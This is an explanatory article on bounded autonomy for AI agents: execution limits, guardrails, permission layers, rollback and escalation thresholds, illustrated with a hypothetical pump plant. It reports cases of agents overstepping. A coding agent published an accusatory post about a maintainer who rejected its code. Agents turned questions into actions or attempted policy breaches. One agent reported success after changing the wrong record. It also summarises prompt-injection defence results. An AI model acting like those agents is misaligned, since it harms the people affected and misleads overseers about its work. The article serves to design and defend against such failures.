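# Bounded autonomy in operational decisions: AI systems that propose and AI agents that act within preset limits

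## What is the difference between a copilot and an agent with limits?

Operational decisions are the routine decisions that keep a business or plant running, such as reordering a part, changing the sequence of jobs on a machine or adjusting a cooling plant. A large company makes thousands of them a day. An AI copilot proposes options and leaves a person to decide and act. A bounded AI agent decides and acts itself, but only within limits that people have set in advance. Engineers call this arrangement bounded autonomy.

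A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows the difference. A plant makes industrial pumps, and its planning system raises 2,000 exceptions a day, which are events that make the current plan unworkable or costly, such as a late delivery or a machine failure. Early one morning, a supplier reports that 400 sets of bearings needed for an order due to start the next day will arrive two days late.

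With a copilot, the planner opens the exception and finds three options. The plant can buy the bearings from a second supplier for an extra $1,800. It can run three other jobs first, start the pump order two days later, and still ship it on the promised date. Or it can split the order and build half the pumps now with bearings from stock. The planner picks the second option and enters the new sequence.

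A bounded agent works out the same three options. Its limits allow it to resequence up to five jobs, as long as no customer's delivery date moves, and to spend up to $1,000 extra on replacement parts. Running three jobs first falls within those limits, so the agent changes the sequence and logs the change. If the second supplier had been the only workable option, the agent would have passed the decision to a planner, because $1,800 exceeds its spending limit.

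### Five steps in one decision

The late bearings take the plant through five steps: noticing, analysing, choosing, executing and checking.

| Step | At the plant | Who does it with a copilot | Who does it with a bounded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The supplier's new date leaves an order without bearings | Software | Software |
| Analysing | Which jobs could run first, and what each option costs | Software | Software |
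| Choosing | One of the three options | Planner | Software within the limits, planner outside them |
| Executing | The new sequence goes into the production system | Planner | Software within the limits, planner outside them |
| Checking | Did the order start on its new date, and did anything else slip? | Planner | Software logs the result, and people review it later |

Copilots and agents with limits notice and analyse in the same way. An agent need not be the better analyst, and both systems could use the same model. They differ in who chooses and executes a change, and in when a person checks it. A planner using a copilot sees the new sequence before anything in the plant moves, whereas people see an agent's change only after it is made, if at all.

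The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's cycle as gathering context, taking action, and observing the outcome. A copilot stops after gathering context and waits for a person's decision.

### Limits, guardrails and escalation

An execution limit is a preset restriction on what an agent may do, by type of action, size, rate, total or circumstance. The five-job rule limits size. The plant could also cap the agent at 40 resequencings an hour (a rate) or $10,000 of extra purchases a day (a total), and forbid all changes during stocktaking (a circumstance).

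A guardrail is software outside the AI model that applies the rules limiting what an agent may do, by blocking, changing or holding an action before it takes effect. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for factory agents in which a verification module compares each proposed action with parameter ranges, equipment states and safety requirements. The module holds any action that needs human authorisation until someone records an approval.

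The people responsible for the plant have to write the limits. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, argues that accountable humans must decide in advance which actions need review and which nobody may delegate, and record those decisions as policy. The agent works within the policy and has no part in writing it. The paper also argues that the agent should have less authority when the evidence is weaker. At the pump plant, that could mean a lower spending limit on days when the stock count is out of date.

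Escalation means handing a decision to a person instead of executing it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) lists typical occasions: the system's confidence in an answer falls below a threshold, its inputs contradict one another, or the situation lies outside its permitted scope. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a stricter technical definition, in which the agent stops and resumes only when a higher authority responds. That authority can also be a more powerful agent or other software, but here it is always a person. If the agent escalates the bearings at six in the morning and has to wait until noon for an answer, the plant spends six hours on a plan already known to be unworkable.

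People can also step in unasked. An override is a person's change to, or rejection of, what the system proposed or did.

### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers were working on supervised autonomous machines long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It covered supervisory control, in which a machine makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally intervenes or reprograms it. A bounded agent in a planning office fits that description well.

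The ten levels of automation come from the same report. At the lowest levels, the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person time to stop it, and at level 7, it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10, the computer decides alone, including whether to tell anyone. A copilot belongs at level 5 or below, and a bounded agent belongs at level 6 or 7 while it stays within its limits.

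According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted their scale of automation levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but the book says it was never meant to.

A more damaging criticism is that one number cannot describe a system with several functions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The pump plant might have software do all the monitoring of supplier messages while a planner still makes every choice. The four functions match the first four steps in the table above, but the model has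 no separate function for checking. This omission matters more once software carries out the actions.

Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes human work rather than simply replacing it. When an agent handles the routine swaps, the planner still handles the awkward cases and now also has a log of the agent's decisions to review.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a newer scale with five levels, each named after the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper compares the levels by following one hypothetical agent, with the same model, tools and computer, through the same research request at each level.

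At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest actions but carries them out only with approval. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and do tasks, and the user can edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any moment. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and acts, asking for preferences and expert knowledge along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over its work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot continue alone because a step has failed, a password is missing or an action is consequential enough to need approval. At level 5 the user is an observer, with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

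Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is simple and well defined. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

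The calculator example fits a bounded agent quite well. Because execution limits reduce what the agent can do, it is reasonable to let it act without being asked. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* states that restricting an agent's actions lowers the risk and may permit more autonomy within the same compliance rules.

Ren and colleagues also use five levels, but on their scale a factory agent gains autonomy as it becomes more capable. The levels run from a tool that retrieves documents and runs calculations to an agent that improves its own strategies. An agent on the second level completes well-defined tasks within explicit boundaries and needs a person when something unexpected happens. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability but concede that capability can influence autonomy, and their proposed test relies on capability more than their argument suggests. An evaluator would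 first run the agent with no help, then add user involvement until it passed a set accuracy. An agent that passes alone is rated level 5, but this result measures its capability and shows little about how much autonomy its designers allow. Capability probably sets a ceiling, and the company chooses a level below it. Separating autonomy from capability is still useful in practice, because a better model is not automatically a reason to widen the limits.

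A bounded agent sits at level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. They recommend that level for work with many lower-stakes decisions, where automation saves the user effort. Most of the pump plant's 2,000 exceptions are of that kind. Under their scheme, the user can also name in advance which actions need approval. They leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action. Preset limits avoid part of that problem, since a guardrail can compare $1,800 with $1,000 without any judgement from the model.

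Level numbers do not carry over from one scale to another, so a vendor's claim of "level 5" means little unless the buyer knows which scale it refers to. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what an agent can do and what it may do, and also has five levels, A1 to A5. At A2 the agent recommends and people do all the executing. At A3 it acts, but people supervise it and can interrupt or reverse what it does. At A5 it holds delegated authority and acts within authorised policies and boundaries. An A5 agent therefore still has limits, whereas the user of Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent can only switch it off.

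The word "copilot" is also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues think it suits level 1, and they give Microsoft Copilot as an example of a system that stays in the background until the user calls on it. Software companies also use the word for systems that draft a complete plan and wait for someone to approve it. The definition used here covers both. If nothing changes in the plant until a person acts, the system is a copilot, even if that act is a single click and software then fills in the forms.

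### One system, several kinds of authority

A company can use a copilot for some tasks and a bounded agent for others within the same system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task, tool and company policy. It lists three common patterns: the agent waits for approval before every consequential action, it acts and then shows its results for inspection, or it runs alone until a risk signal halts it. The first pattern is a copilot, and a bounded agent usually combines the other two.

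At the pump plant, one system could resequence jobs by itself, buy parts up to $1,000, and only make proposals when a customer's delivery date is at stake. The same software and model would then be an agent for the machine schedule and a copilot for customer promises. The plant therefore has to decide for each type of action, rather than for the system as a whole, who may carry it out and up to what size.

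One good basis for setting these limits is how easily people can undo an action. *Separating Capability from Permission* contrasts a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, where people can restore an earlier version, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. A new job sequence is like the code change until the first job starts, because people can't undo a cut in metal. The limits can also depend on how sensitive an action is. *Accountable partial understanding* would let a coding agent write patches and propose tests, but would require independent review before anyone merges a change that affects security.

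A copilot is reliably different from an agent only if it is technically unable to act on its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term action space for the tools, permissions and other systems available to an agent. If a copilot's action space includes permission to write to the production system, only its instructions keep it from acting as an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents in which agents failed their users, found cases where an agent turned a request for information into an action with consequences. In a plant, an equivalent failure would be a planner asking what would happen if three jobs ran first, and the software starting those jobs.

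An agent can take types of action that people didn't have in mind. In one incident in the same study, a project maintainer rejected code from an autonomous coding agent because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Allowing the agent to submit code but not publish posts would address this case, whereas limiting the amount of code would not.

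### What each arrangement costs

With a copilot, a person judges every proposal. The planner may know that the second supplier's last bearings failed inspection, which nobody has entered into any system. But if each of the plant's 2,000 daily exceptions needs two minutes, reviewing them takes about 67 hours of work a day, more than eight full shifts, and a tired planner may approve proposals without reading them. Letting an agent act within limits saves most of that time and attention, but it also removes the review in which the planner might have remembered the failed inspection.

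*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 81 incidents in which users lost control of an agent. In 36 of them, the agent was working towards a goal without user input at every step, which left fewer chances to intervene before its actions took effect. The other 45 occurred at lower autonomy, mostly within the exchange between user and agent, where the user's ordinary means of instructing the agent failed. Users can therefore lose control even when they are closely involved in the work. Because these are counts and not rates, they do not show which arrangement fails more often per decision.

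Feng and colleagues note that when information is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. They also see a risk in leaving the user out, because people who hand over a task lose the practice that keeps them good at it. The pump plant will still need planners who can judge the exceptions its agent escalates.

Limits may hinder an agent less than one would expect. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) compared a constrained agent with an unconstrained one on 25 business tasks. The constrained agent completed 23 tasks. The unconstrained agent completed 17 and made two unsafe changes to data, even though it had more actions available, fewer validation checks and no delays for confirmation. The test is small, and it comes from a paper that argues for constraints. Because it compares two agents, it also cannot settle whether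 the plant should prefer an agent to a copilot.

The choice between a copilot and an agent with limits depends heavily on how soon a mistake does damage. Suppose the agent enters a poor job sequence at 7:00 and a planner notices at 8:00. If the first job starts at noon, the planner can restore the old sequence and the plant loses almost nothing. But if the first job started at 7:05, the machine has already been making the wrong parts for most of an hour.

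## How are an agent's limits written and enforced?

People write an agent's limits as conditions that software can test, such as "no more than $1,000 extra per order". An instruction such as "be careful with expensive parts" doesn't work as a limit, because someone still has to judge what counts as expensive.

### Seven kinds of limit

Most limits restrict one of seven things. The examples below are for the pump plant and use invented numbers.

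| Kind of limit | What the software checks | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | What the agent is trying to do | It may resequence jobs and order parts, but not change a supplier's bank details |
| Permitted objects | Which plant, supplier or account the action affects | It may order only from 40 approved suppliers |
| Size of one action | How large the change is | It may move up to five jobs, or spend up to $1,000 extra |
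| Rate | How often the agent acts | It may resequence 40 times an hour |
| Running total | How much its actions add up to | It may spend $10,000 extra a day |
| Required state of the data | Whether the information is good enough to act on | The stock count must be less than 24 hours old |
| Reversibility | Whether people can undo the action | It may move only jobs that have not started |

A list of permitted actions is too coarse on its own, so the limits must also cover the fields within each action. *ToolFence* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, gives the example of a payment tool with two fields, recipient and amount. If the list only permits the tool, the model can still enter any recipient. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes an email agent with a fixed list of recipients that the system's other safety checks cannot override.

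Limits on the state of the data are easy to forget because they concern the agent's information rather than its actions. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent platform that helps run recommendation systems at the Chinese company Tencent. In one session, a check before a training run found three separate faults in the incoming data that would otherwise have corrupted the training unnoticed. A planning agent depends on its data in the same way, since a wrong stock count produces a wrong order even if the agent's reasoning is flawless.

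Reversibility comes in degrees. *Atomix* (2026), a system for managing the effects of agents' actions, gives the example of a trip booking in which the traveller can get a refund on a held flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but nobody can take back the confirmation email. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a graded reversibility score for this reason. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training page for software developers, recommends full automation only where failures are reversible. Applied strictly, that rule would stop the plant's agent from buying anything it could not return. The plant could reasonably exempt small purchases, since buying an unreturnable $40 box of gaskets by mistake would waste about $40.

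### Why a limit on each order is not enough

Suppose the plant lets its agent place routine reorders of up to $500 each and sets no other limit. If each of the 2,000 daily exceptions leads to a $500 order, the agent can spend $1 million in a day without breaking a rule. A fault as small as a stock record stuck at zero could cause this, because the agent may reorder the same part every time it checks the record. A daily spending limit of $20,000 would stop it after 40 such orders.

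*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Three purchases of $90 each pass a limit of $100 per purchase, but together they cost $270 and exceed a daily cap of $250. To catch this, software has to keep a running total and attribute each purchase to the right account. If the plant ran four copies of its agent and each kept its own total, together they could spend four times the daily cap.

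*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) tested two checks on 500 requests to transfer money, each valid on its own. A check with no memory approved all 500, while one that used the same scoring rules but also kept a history approved 2. The paper acknowledges that the first result follows from the check's design, so the experiment illustrates a logical point more than it measures anything. A check that uses history can also block legitimate requests, for example if a storm closes a port and a plant needs to place 100 replacement orders in an hour.

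The software also has to count each purchase against the budget before it happens. Suppose $1,000 of the day's budget is left and two copies of the agent each want to spend $900. If both check the total before either buys, both orders go through. *Agent libOS* (2026), a software layer for running agents, avoids this by reserving the maximum cost before an action starts and correcting the figure afterwards. It releases the reservation if the action certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the full amount as spent. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, likewise counts an attempt to send an email against the limit before the mail tool runs.

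### Instructions, permissions and the application

A company can put a limit in the model's instructions, in the permissions of the tools the model calls, or in the business application that executes the action. At the plant, this application is the purchasing or production system.

| Place | The plant's $1,000 limit | If the model tries to spend $1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A sentence in the text the model receives | The order goes out |
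| Tool permissions | A rule on the cost field of the ordering tool | The check blocks the call |
| Business application | A rule in the purchasing system | The purchasing system rejects the order |

A limit written as an instruction influences what the model produces, but nothing checks the output against it. If the model misreads the instruction or miscalculates the cost, the limit has no effect. Permissions and application rules run as ordinary code after the model makes its proposal, so the same proposal gets the same result however the model arrived at it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls these two approaches soft and hard enforcement. Under soft enforcement, the agent is told how much of its budget remains and is expected to hold back, while under hard enforcement, code outside the model tracks usage and halts the agent when the budget runs out.

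Companies still often put their rules in an agent's instructions. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), customer-service agents are expected to follow policies in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how models choose between tools with narrow permissions and tools with broad ones. Each of the 544 simulated tasks offered three tools of each kind, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. When the researchers made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, models used the broad ones more often. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool without trying a narrow one in 5 tasks, after trying one in 13, and after trying two in 35.

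The researchers then added explicit rules to the instructions of three small Qwen3 models, telling them to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving to a more powerful one. The rules helped, but less once the narrow tools began to fail. Extra training helped more, though Qwen3-8B still used a broad tool in 27% of tasks, down from 65%. Newer and larger models may follow such rules better, but at the pump plant, a model that broke a rule in 1% of decisions would still break it 20 times a day.

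#### What permissions can do

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a program between the agent and its tools to check every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its fields. At the plant, a rule might allow the ordering tool only if the supplier is on the approved list and the extra cost is at most $1,000. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the program blocks any call that no rule covers. After blocking a call, the program can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

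Shi and colleagues measured protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

In these tests a language model wrote the rules for each task and revised them as the agent learned more. A separate program compared each revision with the existing rules, applied it if it permitted less, and flagged it for approval if it permitted more. Only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo needed approval. In the main tests these were all approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed them instead, no attack succeeded. The plant has less need for automatic revisions, because its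 agent does the same few jobs every day and people can write the rules once.

Companies worry at least as much about honest mistakes as about attackers. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced business policies on simulated customer-service agents. It blocked 93 tool calls across 68 of 600 airline trials and 153 across 131 of 1,368 retail trials, so agents attempted a breach in about one trial in ten. Most often, the agent had tried to act without looking up required information or getting the customer's confirmation. Some agents tried to add bags that nobody had asked for. Agents usually completed the task despite a blocked call, succeeding in 52 of the 68 airline trials and 108 of the 131 retail trials.

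Permissions cannot prevent harm from actions they allow. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into favouring the attacker's product over other valid options. At the plant, an agent could overpay an approved supplier all year without breaking a rule, as long as each order stayed below the limit.

#### What the application adds

A permission rule usually checks the fields of a single call. The purchasing system also holds the company's records, so it can check whether the same order already exists, whether someone blocked the supplier yesterday, and how much all users, human and software, have spent from an account today.

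Records also help enforce rules about procedure. *PolicyGuard* points out that code that checks single calls without access to the conversation cannot determine whether the agent completed a required earlier step. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this by turning a policy into a chart of steps and tracking the agent's progress from outside, which raised a measure of repeated success by 20 points on average. In a plant, the application often already has the necessary record. For example, if the quality department must release a new supplier before the first order, the purchasing system can check for the release.

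Permissions and application rules limit an agent only if it cannot get around them. One version of Progent works as a relay between the agent and outside tools, and it cannot check tools built into the agent. Similarly, the purchasing system's rules cannot stop an agent that can write directly to the system's database.

A limit can also depend on the model by accident. In Microsoft's example, the agent produces a plan with a risk rating, and a program runs low-risk plans without approval. The program is reliable, but if the model supplies the rating and wrongly rates a plan low-risk, the program will run it without approval. Calculating the rating from facts such as the cost and the supplier would be safer.

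It makes sense to set limits in more than one layer. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, mostly budgets for the AI service itself. No code on the customer's side can bypass a spending cap set at the provider, but such a cap is too coarse to limit a single agent within a session. The paper recommends using provider caps as an outer limit, with finer limits inside. For purchases, the plant's bank could provide a similar outer limit by capping monthly spending on the agent's payment card.

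### One purchase order, step by step

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (April 2026), Sohail and Haider describe a design that combines permissions with checks in the application. A layer of software sits between the model and the business application. The model interprets a request and proposes an action, but only the application can carry it out. Sohail and Haider built the design for a system that manages clients, tasks and invoices. The same steps would work for the pump plant's late bearings if the agent proposed ordering 400 sets from the second supplier for an extra $1,800.

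The application first checks which actions the current user may perform and gives the model only those. The list for the plant's agent would include "order parts" but not "approve a new supplier". If the permission check fails with an error, the action stays off the list. An administrator has to publish new functions before they become available to the model. In Sohail and Haider's system, the permissions belong to a person typing requests into a chat window. An agent that works through the night would need its own account, preferably with fewer permissions than a planner has.

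The model then fills in a form with typed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value. For the bearings, the fields would be part number, supplier, quantity, delivery date and price. The model cannot add a field or send the purchasing system a command in free text.

Next, during validation, the software checks the permission again in case it has changed, looks for missing fields, and then applies the same rules that the application uses for orders entered by people. If the delivery date is missing, the error message names that field so that the model can supply the date or ask for it.

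Suppose the plant has two suppliers called Weber, one in Hamburg and one in Linz. If the model enters only "Weber", the software returns both records and changes nothing until someone picks one.

Actions that the company considers sensitive stop at a confirmation gate. The software stores the planned actions and shows them to a person, who can approve them, remove some or cancel them all. The order for the bearings would wait for approval, while a $600 order would go through without it. Where to set the spending limit depends on how much mistakes and reviews cost.

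Finally, the purchasing system places the order using the same code that runs when a planner clicks the button, so its existing checks on users, plants and accounts also apply to the agent.

### A test with the controls on and off

Sohail and Haider tested the design on 25 scenarios, using GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. The scenarios fell into seven families: actions the user was not allowed to take, incomplete requests, ambiguous names, work with several steps, records belonging to another workspace, ordinary permitted tasks, and actions that nobody had published yet. They ran each scenario twice, once with all controls on and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation off but the application's own security checks still running.

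The system completed 23 tasks with the controls on and 17 with them off. It made no unsafe changes with the controls on, but with them off it changed the wrong record in two tasks. In one of these, the user asked it to enter a new phone number for John, and there were three clients called John. The model picked the wrong one and reported success. In the other, it attached a note to the wrong client.

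Permissions could not have caught either mistake. A permission check establishes whether this user may change client records in this workspace, and the user was allowed to change the records of all three Johns. The new data also had a valid format. The record belonged to a different John from the one the user had in mind, and a permission rule cannot detect that. An order for bearings sent to the wrong Weber would also pass, because both suppliers are approved and the part number is genuine. Mistakes of this kind can be caught only by asking someone who knows the answer or by having a person read the order before it goes out. Asking is not fully reliable either, since the system, with the controls on, asked in only three of the four ambiguous scenarios.

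Even with the added layer off, the application's own checks stopped three actions that the user had no permission to take and prevented every change to another workspace's records. For those errors, the added layer mainly produced clearer messages.

Clearer messages may also explain why the controlled system finished more tasks. When a user asked to add a new client named Acme, validation reported that the email address and phone number were missing, and the model asked for them. Without validation, the model received only a general error and guessed twice before succeeding.

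The test has serious weaknesses, most of which are stated in the paper. It covers one application, built and evaluated by the same people, with only six types of action and one trial per scenario. Many of the scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in normal use. Nobody performed the tasks by hand, so the claim that the system was 13.5 times faster than manual work compares about 6 seconds per action with an average of 81 seconds from industry figures.

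Sohail and Haider also switched the three controls off together, never one at a time, so their test cannot show that each missing control increases its own type of failure. They nevertheless list that hypothesis as confirmed. For example, all the multi-step tasks failed with the controls off, and they suggest that the pause for confirmation had helped the model work in order, but the missing validation could equally be the cause. The test does give a concrete example of an error that permissions miss, but a plant cannot use it to decide which control is worth paying for.

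### Rate caps, halts and fallbacks

Some limits are meant to stop an agent that has already gone wrong, and the simplest is a rate cap. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on personal computers, allowed 30 commands a minute in one test. When an agent issued 35, the software ran the first 30 and refused the last five. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) requires this check before any part of the tool runs, so that a refused request leaves nothing behind. Otherwise, a refused purchase might leave a draft order that somebody later sends by mistake.

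An automatic halt stops the agent altogether. The software described in *Agent Contracts* checks total calls, costs and elapsed time between actions, and halts the agent once any total passes its threshold. It cannot measure how much text a model is processing until the call has finished, so the agent can exceed its AI budget by one call. The plant should therefore set the spending threshold a little below what it can afford. The plant might also halt the agent after ten refused actions in an hour, since repeated refusals suggest a problem with the agent, the data or the limits. In Sohail and Haider's evaluation, five consecutive validation failures came from a form that lacked default values.

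People sometimes need to stop one kind of action while the agent's other work continues. In another AgentWall test, a new rule took effect during a running session, without a restart. If a supplier goes bankrupt at 10:00, the plant could block orders to that supplier while the agent keeps resequencing jobs.

Exceptions keep arriving after a halt, and planners can't take over all 2,000 a day. The plant needs a fallback, a simpler rule or controller that takes over from the agent. For parts, this could be the old rule of ordering 200 bearings whenever stock falls below 100. For the machine schedule, it could mean keeping the current sequence and sending planners only the jobs due that day. The fallback will make worse decisions than a working agent, but people can predict them.

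### Undoing actions and half-finished work

Halting an agent in the middle of a task can do damage. Suppose the agent responds to the late bearings by cancelling the delayed order and then ordering from the second supplier. If a limit stops it between the two steps, the plant has no bearings on order.

In the 1980s, database engineers developed a method called a saga, which splits a long task into small steps and gives each step a compensating action that undoes its effects. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this method to AI agents. STRATUS, a system that *POLAR* summarises, keeps a list of executed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. It uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep or undo a group of changes.

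The agent must have permission to undo its own actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* recommends that a policy which authorises an action should also authorise the action that compensates for it. An agent that may place orders but not cancel them can't correct a mistaken order. Undoing an action also becomes harder when several agents work at once. If one agent moves a pump order and another fills the slot this frees on the machine, the first agent can't simply move the order back.

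Delaying lasting effects is often better than reversing them. *Cordon* (2026) keeps an agent's changes in a temporary area and discards them if the task fails. In 15 trials on files, discarding the changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds. The plant could treat a new job sequence the same way and publish it only when it is complete. Effects outside the company are harder to control, and *Atomix* holds back irreversible ones until the rest of the work can safely take effect. The agent should wait for the second supplier to confirm the new bearing order before cancelling the delayed one, so that at worst the plant has too many bearings instead of none.

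An agent sometimes cannot tell whether a step happened. It sends the order for 400 sets, the connection drops, and it gets an error message. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that such an error does not prove that the action failed. The supplier may have received the order and lost the connection while replying. If the agent resends the order, 800 sets may arrive.

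A unique number on each order solves this problem if the supplier's system stores the numbers and ignores repeats. The plant's own records are not enough. If the supplier's system does not block repeats, the agent has to check that system for the order or pass the case to a person, and the $1,800 should count as spent in the meantime. Cancelling the order may not work, because the cancellation can also fail.

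Research on agents has paid little attention to how to reverse an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included a way to roll back changes. Most of the works surveyed are research designs, and commercial planning software may do better. A company buying an agent should ask the vendor which actions the software can reverse, and watch it reverse one that stopped halfway.

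## When should an agent hand a decision to a person?

An agent should escalate a decision to a person when acting alone would cost more, on average, than asking. The loss from a wrong action and the cost of a review determine the escalation threshold, meaning the probability of error above which a person should decide.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's action is wrong, and L the loss if it is. Acting alone then costs pL on average. A review costs c in the reviewer's time and d in delay while the decision waits. Reviewers also miss some errors. If q is the chance that the reviewer misses an error, escalation costs c + d + pqL on average. This is less than pL when

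p > (c + d) / (L(1 − q))

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a review at the pump plant costs $5 of a planner's time and $15 in delay, and that planners miss 30% of errors. If ordering the wrong bearings would cost $2,000, the threshold is $20 / $1,400, or 1.4%. If a poor job sequence would cost $100, it is $20 / $70, or 29%.

An agent should not use one confidence threshold for all actions, because the costs of errors and escalation vary by action. For example, suppose a bearing order and a new job sequence each have a 10% chance of being wrong. For the order, acting alone costs $200 on average and escalating costs $80. For the sequence, acting alone costs $10 on average and escalating costs $23. The agent should escalate the order and make the sequence change itself, even though its confidence is the same for both.

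| Loss if the action is wrong | Threshold if planners miss 30% of errors | Threshold if planners miss 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1.4% | 5% |
| $500 | 5.7% | 20% |
| $100 | 29% | Never escalate |
| $25 | Never escalate | Never escalate |

When tired planners miss 80% of errors, the threshold for the bearings rises from 1.4% to 5%. Worse reviewers are a reason to escalate less, because the plant pays the same $20 for a review that catches fewer mistakes. With a 3% chance of error, the order costs $60 on average if the agent acts alone, $38 with an alert planner and $68 with a tired one. The plant would do better to restore the planner's attention than to raise the threshold.

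The formula assumes that reviewers never turn a correct action into a wrong one. If planners wrongly change 1% of correct orders, the threshold for the $2,000 order doubles to about 2.8%.

### The reject option and learning to defer

The idea is older than AI agents. Chow (1957) designed a character-recognition system that could reject a character instead of guessing, and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the model of this reject option in which the system minimises its expected loss.

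*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a version of this rule for language models. The agent escalates when its probability of being correct is below 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent acts only if it is at least 75% sure. The pump plant's formula gives the same result if reviewers miss nothing and c includes the cost of delay. The paper also proves that a constant bias in the agent's probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. The agent acts too often if it is overconfident and escalates too often if it is underconfident.

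*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. The plant might therefore need different thresholds for two actions with the same L if its error estimates are good for one and poor for the other.

Chow's rule assigns a penalty to rejecting a case but doesn't account for who takes over that case. Learning to defer takes that person into account. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel studied systems that can pass a case to a human decision-maker. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a model to either predict or defer, and adapt it to the particular expert who receives the deferred cases. They treat this as cost-sensitive learning, in which some mistakes count more than others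 during training.

Suppose the plant's planners know the suppliers well but rarely deal with heat treatment. A system that learns to defer would send them a doubtful choice of supplier but might keep an equally doubtful furnace schedule, because the planners would probably do no better than the software on the schedule. In the formula, q would be low for suppliers and high for furnaces. The plant needs records of its planners' decisions to estimate q, and these records become less useful when an experienced planner leaves.

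### Coverage and selective risk

A company can describe an agent's escalation with two numbers. Coverage is the share of decisions that the agent handles alone, and selective risk is the error rate among those decisions. Raising coverage usually raises selective risk, because the agent takes on harder cases.

Suppose the plant could sort its 2,000 daily exceptions into 1,400 easy ones with an error rate of 0.5%, 400 moderate ones at 4% and 200 hard ones at 20%. Planners still miss 30% of errors.

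| What the agent escalates | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 3.2% | 63 |
| Hard exceptions | 90% | 1.3% | 35 |
| Hard and moderate exceptions | 70% | 0.5% | 24 |

The last row has the lowest selective risk but isn't necessarily the best choice. If every error costs $500 and every escalation $20, the plant loses $31,500 a day with no escalation, $21,500 if the agent escalates the hard exceptions, and about $23,900 if it also escalates the moderate ones. The formula gives the same result, since the threshold for a $500 loss is 5.7%, between the moderate and the hard cases.

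Selective risk also counts a $100 mistake and a $2,000 mistake equally, so it could fall while a plant's losses rise. The plant should track the cost of errors as well.

### Where the error probability comes from

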